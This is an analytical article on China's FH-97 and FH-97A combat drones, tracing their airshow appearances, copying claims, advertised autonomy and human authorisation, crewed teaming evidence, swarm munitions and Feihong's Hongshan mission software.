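# China's FH-97 and FH-97A combat drones: loyal wingman and swarm concepts

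## What are the FH-97 and FH-97A, and how far have they come?

The FH-97 and FH-97A are jet-powered combat drones from Aerospace Times Feihong Technology Company (Feihong), a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. They are loyal wingmen, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with a crewed fighter and take over some of its riskier work, such as scouting ahead, jamming radars, acting as a decoy or attacking targets. Feihong exhibited a model of the FH-97 in 2021 and a model of the redesigned FH-97A in 2022. A full-size FH-97A appeared in December 2026, with a shape closer to the 2021 model than to the 2022 one.

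The case for such an aircraft is mostly about cost. A stealth fighter is expensive, its pilot takes years to train, and it carries few missiles because they have to fit inside the fuselage to keep it hard to detect. A cheaper drone can fly in front, search with its own sensors and bring extra missiles, and no pilot dies if an enemy shoots it down. Planners call an aircraft "attritable" if it is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some. Feihong was not early to the idea. Kirton's September 2021 Reuters report, *China unveils 'loyal wingman' armed drone concept*, named the United States, Britain, Australia, India and Russia among the countries developing similar drones.

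Feihong's parent is the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned conglomerate that makes rockets, satellites, missiles and drones. More than one of CASC's subsidiaries, many of which are called academies, builds drones. The China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics makes the CH series, while Feihong is part of the Ninth Academy, according to DefenseMirror's *China Unveils FH-97A Multipurpose Loyal Wingman Drone* (2022). Feihong also sells abroad, and it told the state-run Global Times that it had customers in ten countries (*Electronic warfare, high-speed stealth UAVs star at Airshow China*, 2021). Zhang Zhongyang, a CASC vice president, said in 2021 that the plan was to make Feihong a top international brand. The FH-97 was therefore first shown to the public as a product for sale, though CASC did not say at the time whether it meant to export the drone. Collin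 Koh, a defence researcher whom Kirton interviewed, thought China's own military was the main customer for the country's drones.

Most of the public evidence on the two drones comes from Airshow China, held roughly every two years in the southern city of Zhuhai. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, calls it China's largest arms showcase and the only regular event where the public can see Chinese military hardware, particularly export models, up close. Companies there show models of aircraft they hope to build alongside ones that already fly, so a display is only weak evidence that an aircraft exists, even if the company clearly wants to sell it. The commentary *Zhuhai Reveals Evolution Of Chinese Military Aircraft* gives the example of the MD-22, a supposed Mach 7 demonstrator that dominated headlines in 2022 as a mock-up, and warns that such displays are "sometimes unreliable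 indicators" of what the Chinese military plans to field.

### Three shows as a model

Wu Wei, a representative of CASC's Feihong line, presented the FH-97 at Zhuhai on 29 September 2021. Wu said it could carry different types of weapon and had swarm and electronic warfare capabilities, but gave no specifics. The aircraft in the hall was a mock-up. *China Is Cloning Kratos’ XQ-58A Valkyrie Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Concept*, published by the defence website The War Zone (TWZ) as the show opened, described a trapezoidal fuselage, sharply swept wings, a V-shaped tail, a top-mounted air intake and two small jet engines. An optical sensor sat in a gold-plated window below the nose. The drone seemed to have room inside for wheels, but TWZ could not tell how it would take off or land.

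Feihong's material, as quoted by Global Times, called the FH-97 a "medium-range high-speed UAV" for reconnaissance and strike. Its jobs were to find and fix targets, correct artillery fire, assess damage, and attack with the FH-901, a small loitering munition (an expendable drone with a warhead that can circle while it looks for a target). Chen Jianguo, the company's general manager, argued that speed would help a drone survive and get through modern missile defences. In the company's example of its drones working together, the propeller-driven FH-95 jams the enemy first, the FH-97 breaks through and makes the first strike, and a third drone makes the second. The example includes no crewed fighter. Foreign coverage in 2021 prominently compared the FH-97 to loyal wingmen, and a year later Feihong's chief designer was using the term himself.

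That designer, Deng Shuai, spoke to Global Times when the FH-97A debuted at the November 2022 show. DefenseMirror described the FH-97A as a drone that could accompany crewed aircraft and supply them with intelligence and firepower. Feihong had changed the weapons bay, moved the air intake from the top of the fuselage to the two sides, and moved the optical sensor from below the nose to the top of it. The sensor's new position makes sense if it is meant to look for other aircraft more than for ground targets. Thomas Newdick of TWZ gives the fullest account of the airframe's history in Newdick (2026), *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*. He writes that its makers presented the 2022 arrangement as better suited to air-to-air combat, whereas the original bay had more to do with ground attack.

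A photograph that Air Recognition published from the 2022 show has the FH-97A model next to the FH-901 and several ground-attack guided weapons from CASC's FT family. Chinese reports meanwhile paired the drone with the J-20, the air force's main stealth fighter, according to Chan's *China is working on a new high-speed combat drone to pair with*. Chan calls the exhibit a prototype, but it was a display model, and no flying example was public at that point.

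The FH-97A was exhibited again in November 2024, with a broader advertised role. NextGen Defense reported that it could lead swarms of smaller drones or accompany the J-20, and that it had an enhanced bay for both air-to-air and air-to-ground weapons. The airframe had not visibly advanced. China.com's *珠海航展三型隐身无人机同台有何意味 展现无人航空新阶段* (2026), a reposted blog article and a weak source on most points, says that the 2024 exhibit still had side intakes and that the FH-97A's several earlier appearances were all as a large model.

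### The full-size aircraft of December 2026

The FH-97A at the 2026 Zhuhai show, which runs from 7 to 13 December, is a real airframe. Wu, Fu and Yang (2026), in *第十六届中国航展明日开幕 多款国产先进无人机集中亮相*, a report for Chinese state radio, say this is the first time the type has appeared there as an actual aircraft. Newdick reached the same view from photographs a few days earlier. An intake on top, as on the 2021 model, has replaced the side intakes, and two engine nozzles are visible at the rear.

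Newdick also published a photograph of the new FH-97A taking off from a runway. It is the best public evidence that the drone flies, and it shows that the aircraft can use wheels and an ordinary runway, which the 2021 mock-up had left unclear. The image reached Newdick through the Chinese internet with no date or place attached, and it does not show how many aircraft exist, how many flights they have made or what they did in the air. Li Bo, the CASC representative who spoke to state radio, did not give the number of aircraft or flights either.

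Photographs from Zhuhai also show the insignia of the People's Liberation Army Air Force (PLAAF), China's air force, on the fuselage. Newdick writes that the markings, if authentic, could indicate that Feihong or the air force is evaluating the drone for PLAAF use. They are weaker evidence than a contract or a service designation, because a manufacturer might add them to market the drone to its most likely customer.

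Why the intake moved back is unclear. Newdick suggests several possible reasons, including a more mature aerodynamic layout, simpler development, a changed requirement and lower cost, and adds that the side-intake design could still be under development in parallel. China.com interprets the change as a retreat, with the FH-97A returning for now to the role of a conventional ground-attack drone, in keeping with what Chinese industry can currently build. But Li Bo told Wu and colleagues that the FH-97A can do both air combat and ground attack, and that its internal bay takes either air-to-air missiles or bombs. Li represents CASC, so he is the better source on what it intends. Nobody has published evidence that the aircraft has released either kind of weapon.

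| Zhuhai show | Form | Layout | Stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | FH-97, model | Intake on top, sensor below the nose, two engines | Reconnaissance and strike, with small FH-901 munitions |
| 2022 | FH-97A, model | Intakes on the sides, sensor on top of the nose | Support for crewed aircraft; bay better suited to air combat |
| 2024 | FH-97A, model | Intakes on the sides | Companion to the J-20 or leader of smaller drones |
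| 2026 | FH-97A, full-size aircraft | Intake on top, two engines | Air combat and ground attack |

The table omits size, range and speed because the maker has said almost nothing about them. CASC withheld technical details in 2021. In 2026 Li Bo said only that the aircraft flies high, manoeuvres well and reaches a high subsonic speed, somewhat below the speed of sound.

Published accounts disagree about when the FH-97A first appeared. The design debuted in November 2022, when DefenseMirror and others covered it. Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power as Observed at Its Military Parade*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), incorrectly puts the debut in 2024. *Advanced FH-97A UAV to debut at upcoming Airshow China* (2026), from China's international state broadcaster CGTN, calls the 2026 showing its "public debut", which is true only of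 the aircraft itself. Some Chinese reports from December 2026 still describe side intakes, which match the old model but not the aircraft shown on the tarmac.

### Is it a copy?

Accusations of copying began on the FH-97's first day in public. TWZ put "cloning" in its headline, and Kirton found the drone nearly identical in appearance to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a stealthy, low-cost American drone made by Kratos that first flew in 2019. The resemblance extends to the saw-toothed edges of the weapons bay doors. When the side-intake FH-97A followed in 2022, observers compared it with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed by Boeing's Australian subsidiary.

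The Valkyrie has one engine and the FH-97 has two, which TWZ attributed to the limits of China's jet engine industry. A second engine changes the air ducts, the fuel system and the whole rear fuselage, so a builder could not simply reproduce the American drawings. The Valkyrie is 30 feet (about 9 metres) long with a wingspan of 27 feet. TWZ judged the 2021 model to be similar in size, and Newdick thinks the 2026 aircraft is larger, but both are estimates from pictures. Kratos also designed the Valkyrie to operate without runways, using rockets to launch and a parachute to land, while the FH-97A has so far appeared only on wheels.

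Other countries have designed drones with much the same shape. In 2021, TWZ pointed to Russia's Grom and the drone that India's state-owned HAL is developing for its Combat Air Teaming System. Newdick adds two newer American designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue. Physics explains part of the similarity. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, explained the reasons in Liang (2026), *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, while discussing another Chinese drone with the same features. An intake on top is harder for ground radars to see, leaves space in the fuselage for weapons or landing gear, and sucks in less debris from the runway. A V-shaped tail replaces separate horizontal and vertical surfaces, so it has fewer parts to reflect radar, and it makes the aircraft easier to control than one with no tail.

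So the outline alone proves little. Feihong's designers had surely seen the Valkyrie, whose shape had been public for two years, and the bay doors suggest they looked closely. But TWZ and Kirton argued from appearance, and neither offered evidence that Feihong had obtained American technical data. The Ghost Bat charge now concerns a model, and the flying aircraft lacks that model's most distinctive features.

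### The drone at the Beijing parade

In August 2025, a grainy picture emerged of a drone on a truck, ready for the 3 September military parade in Beijing. Many observers thought it was the FH-97. The Aviationist (2025) initially linked it to the FH-97 and FH-97A, and expected that China's military would almost certainly buy it because China traditionally displays new systems at parades. TWZ's *Glimpses Of China’s New Air Combat Drones Emerge Ahead Of Massive Military Parade* was more cautious. It expected at least five types of wingman drone and said some of the objects might be mock-ups.

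Moriki Aita of NIDS, writing in a personal capacity two days after the parade, drew the boldest conclusion, judging it highly likely that a new drone shown there was already entering mass production. He had predicted that the FH-97A would take part. The drone that appeared instead kept, in his view, the general shape of the FH-97 series but had a single intake on top. He based his judgment on CASC's steady work on the series and on a Chinese general's statement to the press before the parade that everything on display would be "active-duty main battle equipment".

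Newer reports undercut the link to Feihong. On 4 December 2026, CCTV News' *倒计时3天！这些神秘装备即将揭晓* (2026) identified a mystery drone from the parade, now on show at Zhuhai, as the GJ-12. China Youth Daily's *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026) calls it the air force's new stealth wingman and says it was described at the parade only as an "unmanned wingman". The GJ-12 has the top intake and V-shaped tail one would expect from Aita's account. State radio lists the GJ-12 and the FH-97A as separate aircraft and says the GJ-12 hides its engine exhaust well, whereas the FH-97A's two nozzles are plainly visible.

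The match is still an inference from shape. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reported at least two new wingman types in the parade, so the drone under the tarpaulin in August may not be the one Aita wrote about. Two days before CCTV named the GJ-12, Newdick wrote that nobody had established whether the covered drone was an FH-97. China Youth Daily does not say who builds the GJ-12, so it and the FH-97A could still share an ancestor. Even so, the argument that the FH-97A must be close to service because it, or something very like it, was driven through Beijing is now much weaker.

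According to Aita, many Western analysts in 2024 did not expect the FH-97 to be in large-scale service before 2029. Aita thought the parade showed China moving faster, but if the drone in question was the GJ-12, the parade is evidence of progress in a different programme. Two years after that forecast, the FH-97A has gone from a model to an aircraft that takes off from a runway, which is respectable progress but still consistent with large-scale service in 2029 or later. To use it in large numbers, the air force would still have to finish testing it, order it, and train units to use it. The GJ-12, which already has an air force designation and a place in the air force's own display at Zhuhai, may be competing for the same money. Neither Newdick nor Wu and colleagues mention an order for the FH-97A.

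## What does Feihong say the AI does, and has teaming been shown?

Feihong has described the FH-97A's AI in two different ways. In 2022 its chief designer, Deng Shuai, presented the drone as a helper that gathers information for a fighter pilot. In December 2026 the company presented it as an aircraft that can complete an attack by itself once a person authorises it. No known public record shows the FH-97A doing either. The drone that China has filmed flying with crewed fighters is the GJ-11, which comes from another company.

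### A pilot who commands a formation

Deng described the idea in an interview at the 2022 airshow, which Fan, Liu and Cao (2022) published in Chinese as *“带刀侍卫”来了!国产“忠诚僚机”武器系统首次公开亮相!* In DefenseMirror's English version, he calls the drone a sensor, an "ammunition depot" and an "intelligent assistant" for the pilot. Each drone would collect information about its own part of the fight, filter it and merge it into a wider picture to help the pilot make decisions. The pilot would then act more as a formation commander than as a traditional flyer. The AI in this account mostly sorts information, though Deng also claimed that the drone could evade attacks intelligently. He did not say that its software would choose targets or decide to fire.

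Deng described three kinds of teaming. The simplest is scouting for special-mission aircraft, a category that includes large radar and surveillance planes. The FH-97A flies ahead and looks for ground and air threats, while the crewed aircraft stays back and changes its route if the drone finds one. The drone can also cover places and times that the larger aircraft could not cover alone. Deng did not list the data the drone would send, but a warning would need to include what the threat is, where it is and which way it is moving. A delay of a few seconds would rarely matter, because the crewed aircraft only has to turn away in time.

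The FH-97A can help a fighter suppress air defences. It carries electronic reconnaissance and jamming equipment, and flies close to enemy radars to jam them so that the fighter can get through. Deng added that it could jam important radio installations for long periods to paralyse the whole defence. The drone would have to send the fighter the radars' locations and which ones it is jamming. The fighter would have to send back its route and timing, so that the jamming starts before a radar can detect it.

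The third kind, cooperative targeting, places the greatest demands on the data link. The drone flies ahead of the formation, finds an enemy aircraft and measures its position and movement precisely enough to guide a missile. It sends these measurements to the fighter over a link that is meant to be hard for the enemy to detect, and the fighter shoots first. A fighter that switches on its own radar can give itself away, so much of the benefit would come from leaving that radar off. But the measurements have to be recent. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, so a report that is still useful as a warning may be useless for aiming. The drone also has to know its own position accurately, because any error carries over to its estimate of the target's position.

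Deng called the drone an ammunition depot, but it does not fire a missile in any of these three cases. Fan and colleagues reported that the internal bay could hold eight very small air-to-air missiles, and that the wings and belly could carry more missiles, fuel tanks or jamming pods. Aita cites a report that the 2024 exhibit carried the PL-15, a long-range air-to-air missile. Deng did not say whether the fighter pilot, an operator on the ground or the drone's software would fire the missiles.

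He did say that the FH-97A's data link uses several frequency bands and works with every crewed type in service, so they need no extra equipment or modification. That is plausible for receiving a target's position, which a fighter's existing link and displays may already handle. It is less plausible for commanding a formation, because the pilot would need a way to give the drones tasks and see what they are doing, which means at least new cockpit software.

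Deng acknowledged that the FH-97A could not yet operate from ships and that aerial refuelling was still a plan. But he described teaming in the present tense at a show where the aircraft was a model, so his account is best taken as describing what Feihong was trying to build.

### One engagement under two kinds of control

The newer description comes from a short promotional text, *利剑向空 猎空制胜——FH-97A* (2026), which a stock-market account reposted on the Chinese portal Sina on 2 December without naming the original author. No original from CASC, Feihong or the trade newspaper China Space News has surfaced. The wording still seems to be the company's own, because Wu and colleagues use many of the same phrases in their state radio report, some of them in quotes from CASC's Li Bo. Their report omits the most important sentence, which describes what happens after a person gives authorisation. The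 main support for that claim is Newdick, who also attributes it to Feihong.

According to that sentence, the FH-97A can fight under remote control with a human in the loop or, after human authorisation, independently complete a kill chain of detecting, controlling, striking and assessing. Feihong does not define "controlling", which here probably means tracking the target and managing the attack.

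The four-step phrase is common in the Chinese arms trade. Fu Yifei (2026), in *航天科工全域攻防装备五大体系亮相中国航展*, reports that CASIC, a state-owned missile maker separate from CASC, used it at the same show for its WJ-700 drones. CASIC applies the phrase to a whole system of reconnaissance drones, attack drones, missiles and command links. Feihong makes the bolder claim that one type of aircraft can do all four steps, but the phrase is not evidence of how good the software is.

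Feihong gives no example of an engagement, so the table uses a simple hypothetical one in which a patrolling FH-97A picks up an unknown aircraft on radar. It shows how the attack would proceed in each mode if Feihong's wording is taken literally.

| Step | Remote control | Autonomous after authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | **A person** directs the drone to the patrol area | **A person** authorises an attack |
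| Detect | The drone sends back its sensor data; **a person** decides whether the aircraft is hostile | The drone finds the aircraft and classifies it |
| Control | **A person** decides to engage and chooses a weapon | The drone tracks the aircraft and moves into position |
| Strike | **A person** orders the launch | The drone launches |
| Assess | **A person** judges the result and decides whether to shoot again | The drone judges the result |

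Under remote control, the link has to carry sensor data to the operator and commands back to the drone throughout the engagement, so an enemy who jams it can stop the attack. In autonomous mode, the link might only have to work once, at the start, which is a large part of the mode's military appeal. The drone could also act faster because it would not have to wait for an operator to respond.

If authorisation comes before all four steps, as the wording suggests, the person approves an attack before the drone has found a target, and software then decides that a particular aircraft is one. Newdick's paraphrase also puts detection after approval. But Feihong may have meant that an operator first sees the aircraft on a screen and approves an attack on it. The person would then have chosen the target, and the drone would track it, fire and check the result autonomously.

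Feihong also does not say how much one authorisation covers. If it covers a single target, the drone should need a new one when it loses track of that aircraft and finds another. If it covers a class of targets, such as enemy fighters, the software would have to distinguish them from friendly ones. An authorisation for an area and a period could even cover aircraft that were nowhere near when the person approved the attack. It is also unclear whether, at the last step of the kill chain, a drone that assesses its first missile as a miss may fire a second without new authorisation.

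Feihong also does not explain whether an operator can withdraw the authorisation, or what the drone does if the link fails before the operator can do so. It could turn back, wait for contact or carry on. Turning back would be the most cautious choice, but an enemy could then end the attack by jamming the link, which is the weakness the autonomous mode is supposed to remove. If the drone carries on, nobody can call it off, even after discovering that the target is a friendly aircraft. A short promotional text is unlikely to cover such details, and Feihong is not known to have published them elsewhere. Without them, "human authorisation" could mean anything from approving one shot to letting the drone attack targets it finds within an area.

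### From wingman to independent fighter

In 2022, Fan and colleagues wrote that such drones could make up for the limited number and ageing of crewed aircraft, and that the FH-97A would fly in close formation with them. The 2026 text begins with the arrival of an age of uncrewed air combat and describes an aircraft that can fight independently in the air and can also attack ground targets. Neither that text nor the FH-97A passage in the report by Wu and colleagues mentions a crewed fighter.

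Feihong has not ruled out the older role. It says the drone can fight alone or with other aircraft, which could include a J-20. But working with the J-20 was the best-known thing about the FH-97A, so it is odd for an advertisement to leave that out.

Chinese media still use the old "loyal wingman" label. On 6 December, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV called the FH-97A the J-20's loyal wingman and said it could both cooperate and fight independently (*连续飞数月的彩虹-T7、歼-20的忠诚僚机、“机器狼”…凤凰记者解密珠海航展精彩看点*, 2026). A Global Times commentary was more careful, saying that people had previously seen it as a wingman for the J-20 and similar fighters (*中国先进无人机扎堆亮相珠海，美国空军：我们面临一个大问题*, 2026).

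The same commentary casts doubt on the kind of independence Feihong now advertises. It argues that drones will have only limited autonomy for a long time and will mostly need to work with crewed aircraft. It therefore favours two-seat fighters such as the J-20S and J-16, in which the person in the back seat can operate the drones while the pilot flies.

Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, made a similar distinction in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). He separated drones controlled by crewed aircraft from drones with AI advanced enough to accompany fighters as genuine wingmen in air combat, and said the latter were "still under development and not yet a reality". Song spoke two weeks before the new FH-97A attracted attention, and he may not know how far Feihong's software has come. But his remark appeared in a state-run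 newspaper with a strong incentive to promote Chinese drones, which is a good reason not to assume that the advertised autonomy is ready for combat.

Feihong's reasons for changing its emphasis are a matter of guesswork. One possible reason is that a drone that does not depend on a J-20 is easier to sell abroad. The air force may also prefer the GJ-12 as its wingman, and Feihong may be looking for a different role. Or the company may think independent air combat sounds more impressive now that other manufacturers have also been showing wingmen for several years.

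Aita, writing for NIDS in September 2025, still saw the FH-97A as a wingman that crewed aircraft would control remotely. Besides carrying missiles, he expected it to carry out reconnaissance, act as a decoy, designate targets, conduct electronic warfare and suppress air defences, which largely matches Deng's list. Aita is clearer about who would command the drones, which would enter the most dangerous airspace while a two-seat J-20S stayed far behind. AI would help the person in the J-20S's rear seat process information and control several drones at once. He expects China to put numbers ahead of quality, at least at first, to gain control of the air near its borders early in a war.

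Aita describes much of the AI as being in the fighter, helping a person manage the drones. In Feihong's 2026 account, the AI is in the drone and takes over the attack. Aita's version depends more on the link between fighter and drone. His commentary is useful for understanding what Chinese planners seem to want, but in part of it he takes official explanations at face value, and he gives no test results for the FH-97A.

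### What has flown together

Feihong reports that the FH-97A has gone through many test flights and confrontation exercises, meaning trials against an opposing side. The text gives no number of flights, dates or results, and it does not identify the opponent or make clear whether the drone was flying autonomously during the exercises. The description could fit a remote pilot flying the FH-97A against another drone or the FH-97A's own software defeating a crewed fighter. The published photograph of a take-off supports the claim of test flights, but there is no comparable evidence for the exercises.

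No known photograph, film or official report shows an FH-97A flying with a crewed fighter, and Newdick's article mentions no such flight. The article also describes no joint formation with other drones. The phrase "flying along with other Chinese CCAs" in its subtitle could suggest one, but seems to mean only that the FH-97A is now flying, as other Chinese CCAs already were.

In November 2025 the Chinese air force released an anniversary film in which a GJ-11 drone flies in formation with a J-20 and a J-16D, the electronic warfare version of the J-16. The GJ-11 is a tailless stealth drone that first flew in 2013 and was developed by Hongdu, a subsidiary of the state aircraft maker AVIC. Wei, in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20*, calls the film the first time China had publicly shown its crewed-uncrewed teaming. Until then the public had seen little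 more than a 2022 animation from the state broadcaster CCTV, in which a two-seat J-20 controlled a group of drones.

The film shows less teaming than that suggests. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) transcribes the radio traffic, in which a controller tells the J-20 pilot that the drone has reached its position and the pilot replies that cooperation with it is established. The aircraft then only hold formation on screen. The Aviationist could not tell whether the drone's own software or an operator on the ground was flying it before the J-20 pilot took charge. The J-20 was a single-seater, which The Aviationist took as a sign that such fighters can also coordinate with drones. But flying beside a drone is much easier than directing one in combat, so the film does not show whether directing one in combat requires a second crew member.

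A year later CCTV publicised a live-fire strike by a GJ-11. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), two operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, worked with colleagues to hit the target with the first shot on the drone's first such mission. CCTV also said that operators control the whole flight from a command cabin, which a transport aircraft can carry to the front. The account doesn't mention a crewed fighter taking part. Beijing has therefore publicised a GJ-11 flying with fighters and a GJ-11 hitting a target, but not a fighter pilot directing the drone to attack. Even China's most publicised strike drone appears to work much more like Feihong's remote-control mode than its autonomous one.

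The GJ-11's progress does not show that the FH-97A has advanced equally. The two drones have different manufacturers, and nobody has published evidence that they share software. They may also suit different tactics. Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China’s GJ-11 UCAV*, considers the GJ-11 a relatively high-end stealth aircraft rather than a cheaper, attritable one. The air force may have learned from the GJ-11 how to fly drones safely alongside fighters, and some of those procedures could carry over to an FH-97A. Feihong would still have to connect its own aircraft to a fighter and test the two together.

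## How would the drone swarms work?

Coverage of the FH-97A uses "swarm" to mean several FH-97As flying in formation, small FH-901 munitions released by a larger drone, or a mixed force of drones, vehicles and boats under Feihong's Hongshan software. CASC has shown an FH-901 apparently destroying a tank, and Hongshan has been used in coordinated swarm flights. But no known footage shows two FH-97As flying together or an FH-97A releasing a munition.

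### FH-97As in formation

Deng Shuai's 2022 plan for drones that pool what they see assumed there would be FH-97As "in large numbers", according to Air Recognition. The state radio report by Wu and colleagues also describes several of the aircraft fighting together. Neither account explains how the drones would divide the work.

A formation would help most with passive sensors, which detect an enemy's radar without transmitting. China.com's *FH-97A真机将首次亮相中国航展 揭秘空中侦察先锋* (2026), a reposted blog article, describes the FH-97A flying ahead, picking up radar signals and locating the threat. At any one moment, a single drone may be able to measure only the direction of the radar. A second drone some distance away measures a different direction, and the radar is where the two lines cross. If each direction can be wrong by one degree, each line can be off by about 1.7 kilometres at a range of 100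 kilometres. Spreading the drones out makes the crossing point more precise, but they then depend on a longer radio link, which is easier to jam.

The drones would also have to divide up targets, or two of them might fire at the same aircraft while another gets through. One drone could lead and assign targets, which is simple, but the swarm would lose its coordinator if the enemy shot that drone down. Alternatively, all the drones could use the same rules to divide targets among themselves. This method copes better with losses, but the drones would need to have much the same information about the fight. Feihong has not said which method it has chosen.

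### Small munitions from a larger drone

The FH-901 is a tube-launched loitering munition that resembles the American Switchblade. The exporter ALIT displayed two versions in Bangkok in 2022, according to Defense Update's *A New Chinese Loitering Weapon Appears in Thailand* (2022). The FH-901 weighs 9 kg, including a 3.5 kg warhead, and the FH-901A weighs 3.5 kg with a 0.5 kg warhead. Defense Update also gives an endurance of more than 60 minutes, a cruising speed of 100 km/h and a top speed of 180 km/h before the final dive, but it is unclear which version these figures describe.

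The best available figure for the length is 1.2 metres, which the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* gives for the CH-901. TWZ thought CH-901 was the FH-901's earlier name. The newspaper also says the CH-901 can fly for up to 120 minutes, twice the later figure. A heavier warhead might explain the difference. The CH-901 seems to be in Chinese service, a conclusion that Lin and Singer's *Come see China's new hexacopters and self-detonating drones* draws from a display at China's Military Museum.

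According to Global Times, Feihong's 2021 material assigned the FH-901 to manoeuvring targets and "sensitive" ones, a term it did not define. A loitering munition suits moving targets because it can circle with its camera on until a vehicle leaves cover, then adjust its dive as the vehicle moves. At 180 km/h it can catch a truck or a tank, but not a fast aircraft. Majumdar's *China demonstrates new UAV capabilities*, published by the defence publisher Janes, reported that CASC released a video in September 2022 of an FH-901 destroying a tank from above. Army Recognition's *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation unveils FH-901* (2022) says only that the weapon "appears to be" an FH-901. Neither report says that the tank was moving.

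Both reports repeat a Global Times statement that a larger drone can release the FH-901 in flight. The only known pictures of this are in a conceptual video that CASC showed in 2021. According to TWZ, the munitions in the video launch from the FH-97's weapons bay. A real test in 2020 launched a swarm of similar-looking munitions from a truck and helicopters. That experience is useful, but a helicopter can fly as slowly as the munition does. The FH-97A reaches around 900 km/h, a high subsonic speed and five times the FH-901's top speed in level flight. It would have to slow down a lot for the release, or the munition would need a canister or parachute to protect its wings until it slowed down. The American Valkyrie has released a small drone from its bay, so the problem is solvable, but Feihong has not shown that it has solved it.

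Controlling the munitions after release is also difficult. Defense Update reports that the munition has a line-of-sight data link with a range of 15 kilometres. Sengupta, reporting on the 2022 Zhuhai show for the Indian magazine *Force*, describes a truck that launches 18 similar munitions and explains that without the link they can still fly to a fixed target, but nobody can redirect them to a new one. The truck has a sensor mast that improves its line of sight. A drone overhead would have a much better line of sight because fewer hills would block it, but an FH-97A flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute. It would have to circle close to the targets, where air defences could reach it, or leave the munitions to choose targets without a person watching. Feihong has published nothing about how human authorisation would work for munitions released this way.

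It is also unclear how many FH-901s would fit. Counts of eight and twelve circulate, but neither is known to come from Feihong, and the eight may have been confused with the eight small air-to-air missiles of the 2022 design. The limit is more likely to be the size of the bay and its launcher than weight. Twelve FH-901s weigh 108 kg without their launch tubes, and TWZ gives the similarly sized Valkyrie a maximum take-off weight of about 2,700 kg. Feihong has not published the dimensions of the bay or the launcher.

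The FH-901 is well documented as a payload for the 2021 concept, but the current FH-97A may not be meant to carry it. Sengupta reported that the 2022 redesign replaced the original bay with a launcher that drops down from the fuselage, and he expected it to fire small interceptors at incoming missiles. Shephard Media's *IDEX 2025* (2025) reported that Feihong still showed the FH-901 next to the FH-97 and FH-95 in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and recalled earlier reports that both drones were meant to carry it. However, Li Bo lists only air-to-air missiles and bombs for the current bay. China.com adds the FH-901 to the list, but it also describes the aircraft as a smaller J-20, which fits the old model better than the new airframe.

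### Hongshan, the software for mixed groups

Feihong's 2021 example of cooperation was a fixed sequence in which one drone jams, the FH-97 strikes and another drone strikes again. Hongshan is software meant to plan such sequences automatically and assign the tasks. At the 2024 airshow, Feihong used it mainly to demonstrate coordinated swarm flights. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) describes a new version due at the 2026 show, based on a report in China Space News.

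The new version connects drones with uncrewed ground vehicles and boats, both military and civilian, and covers defence against enemy drones. It first combines reconnaissance from all of them into one picture. It then simulates the battle, uses AI to generate a plan of attack and, after the strike, assesses how well the plan worked. Feihong calls the architecture open, meaning that other manufacturers' machines can join if they follow its standards for interfaces and data. These standards may matter more in practice than the AI planning, because two drones that report positions in different formats, or with unsynchronised clocks, cannot build a common picture.

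Hongshan's claimed abilities have grown in two years from keeping drones in formation to proposing what they should attack, but the evidence for them has not grown as much. Liang reports that the different machines at this year's show will form groups and respond to changing conditions, "completing the entire operational process through closed-loop simulation", so at least part of the attack will be simulated. Feihong also rates Hongshan as comparable to foreign systems and better in some areas, but Liang names no foreign system and gives no measurements.

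No known source says that Hongshan controls the FH-97A. Liang mentions the drone only when recalling earlier airshows, and neither Newdick nor the FH-97A passage in the state radio report mentions Hongshan. Feihong makes both, so it very likely plans to connect them, but they may not work together yet. The FH-97A has only recently appeared in flight-test photographs, so using it in a public swarm demonstration would be risky.

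### A command sent 2,600 kilometres

Feihong planned to set up a command centre at the Zhuhai show and send orders to an aerospace base in Damao Banner, Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. Satellites and drone data links were to carry the orders "almost instantly". Feihong had not announced a result by 6 December, the day before the show opened.

Liang does not say what kind of satellite Feihong will use. If it is geostationary, it stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometres. A command travels up to the satellite and down to the drone, some 72,000 kilometres in all, and at the speed of light this takes about 0.24 seconds. The drone's reply takes as long again:

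2 × 72,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.48 s

250 m/s × 0.48 s ≈ 120 m

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers about 120 metres between a command leaving Zhuhai and the reply arriving. Two aircraft approaching each other, each at that speed, come 240 metres closer. These are minimum figures because encryption and processing also take time. If an operator needs a second to look at the screen and decide, the drone flies another 250 metres. The 2,600 kilometres on the ground add little to the delay, since the signal would travel almost as far to reach a drone just outside Zhuhai. A satellite in low orbit would cut the signal delay to a small fraction of its current length.

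A half-second delay is harmless when the order is to search a valley, but too long for keeping a safe distance from a neighbouring drone or dodging a missile. Song Zhongping told Liang that the distant machines must be able to make their own decisions to compensate for the satellite delay. A person in Zhuhai can set the task, but software on the drone has to fly it and react quickly. Song also said that Hongshan seemed to have overcome the usual problems of delay, data formats and timing, but he was speaking two weeks before the show opened. No engineering can remove the delay of a geostationary relay, so Feihong can only design the drones so that it matters less.

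The chain of command may cause far longer delays than the satellite. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the Chinese military's newspaper consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. If an operator has to wait two minutes for a superior's approval, a drone flying at 250 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in that time.

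### What a demonstration leaves out

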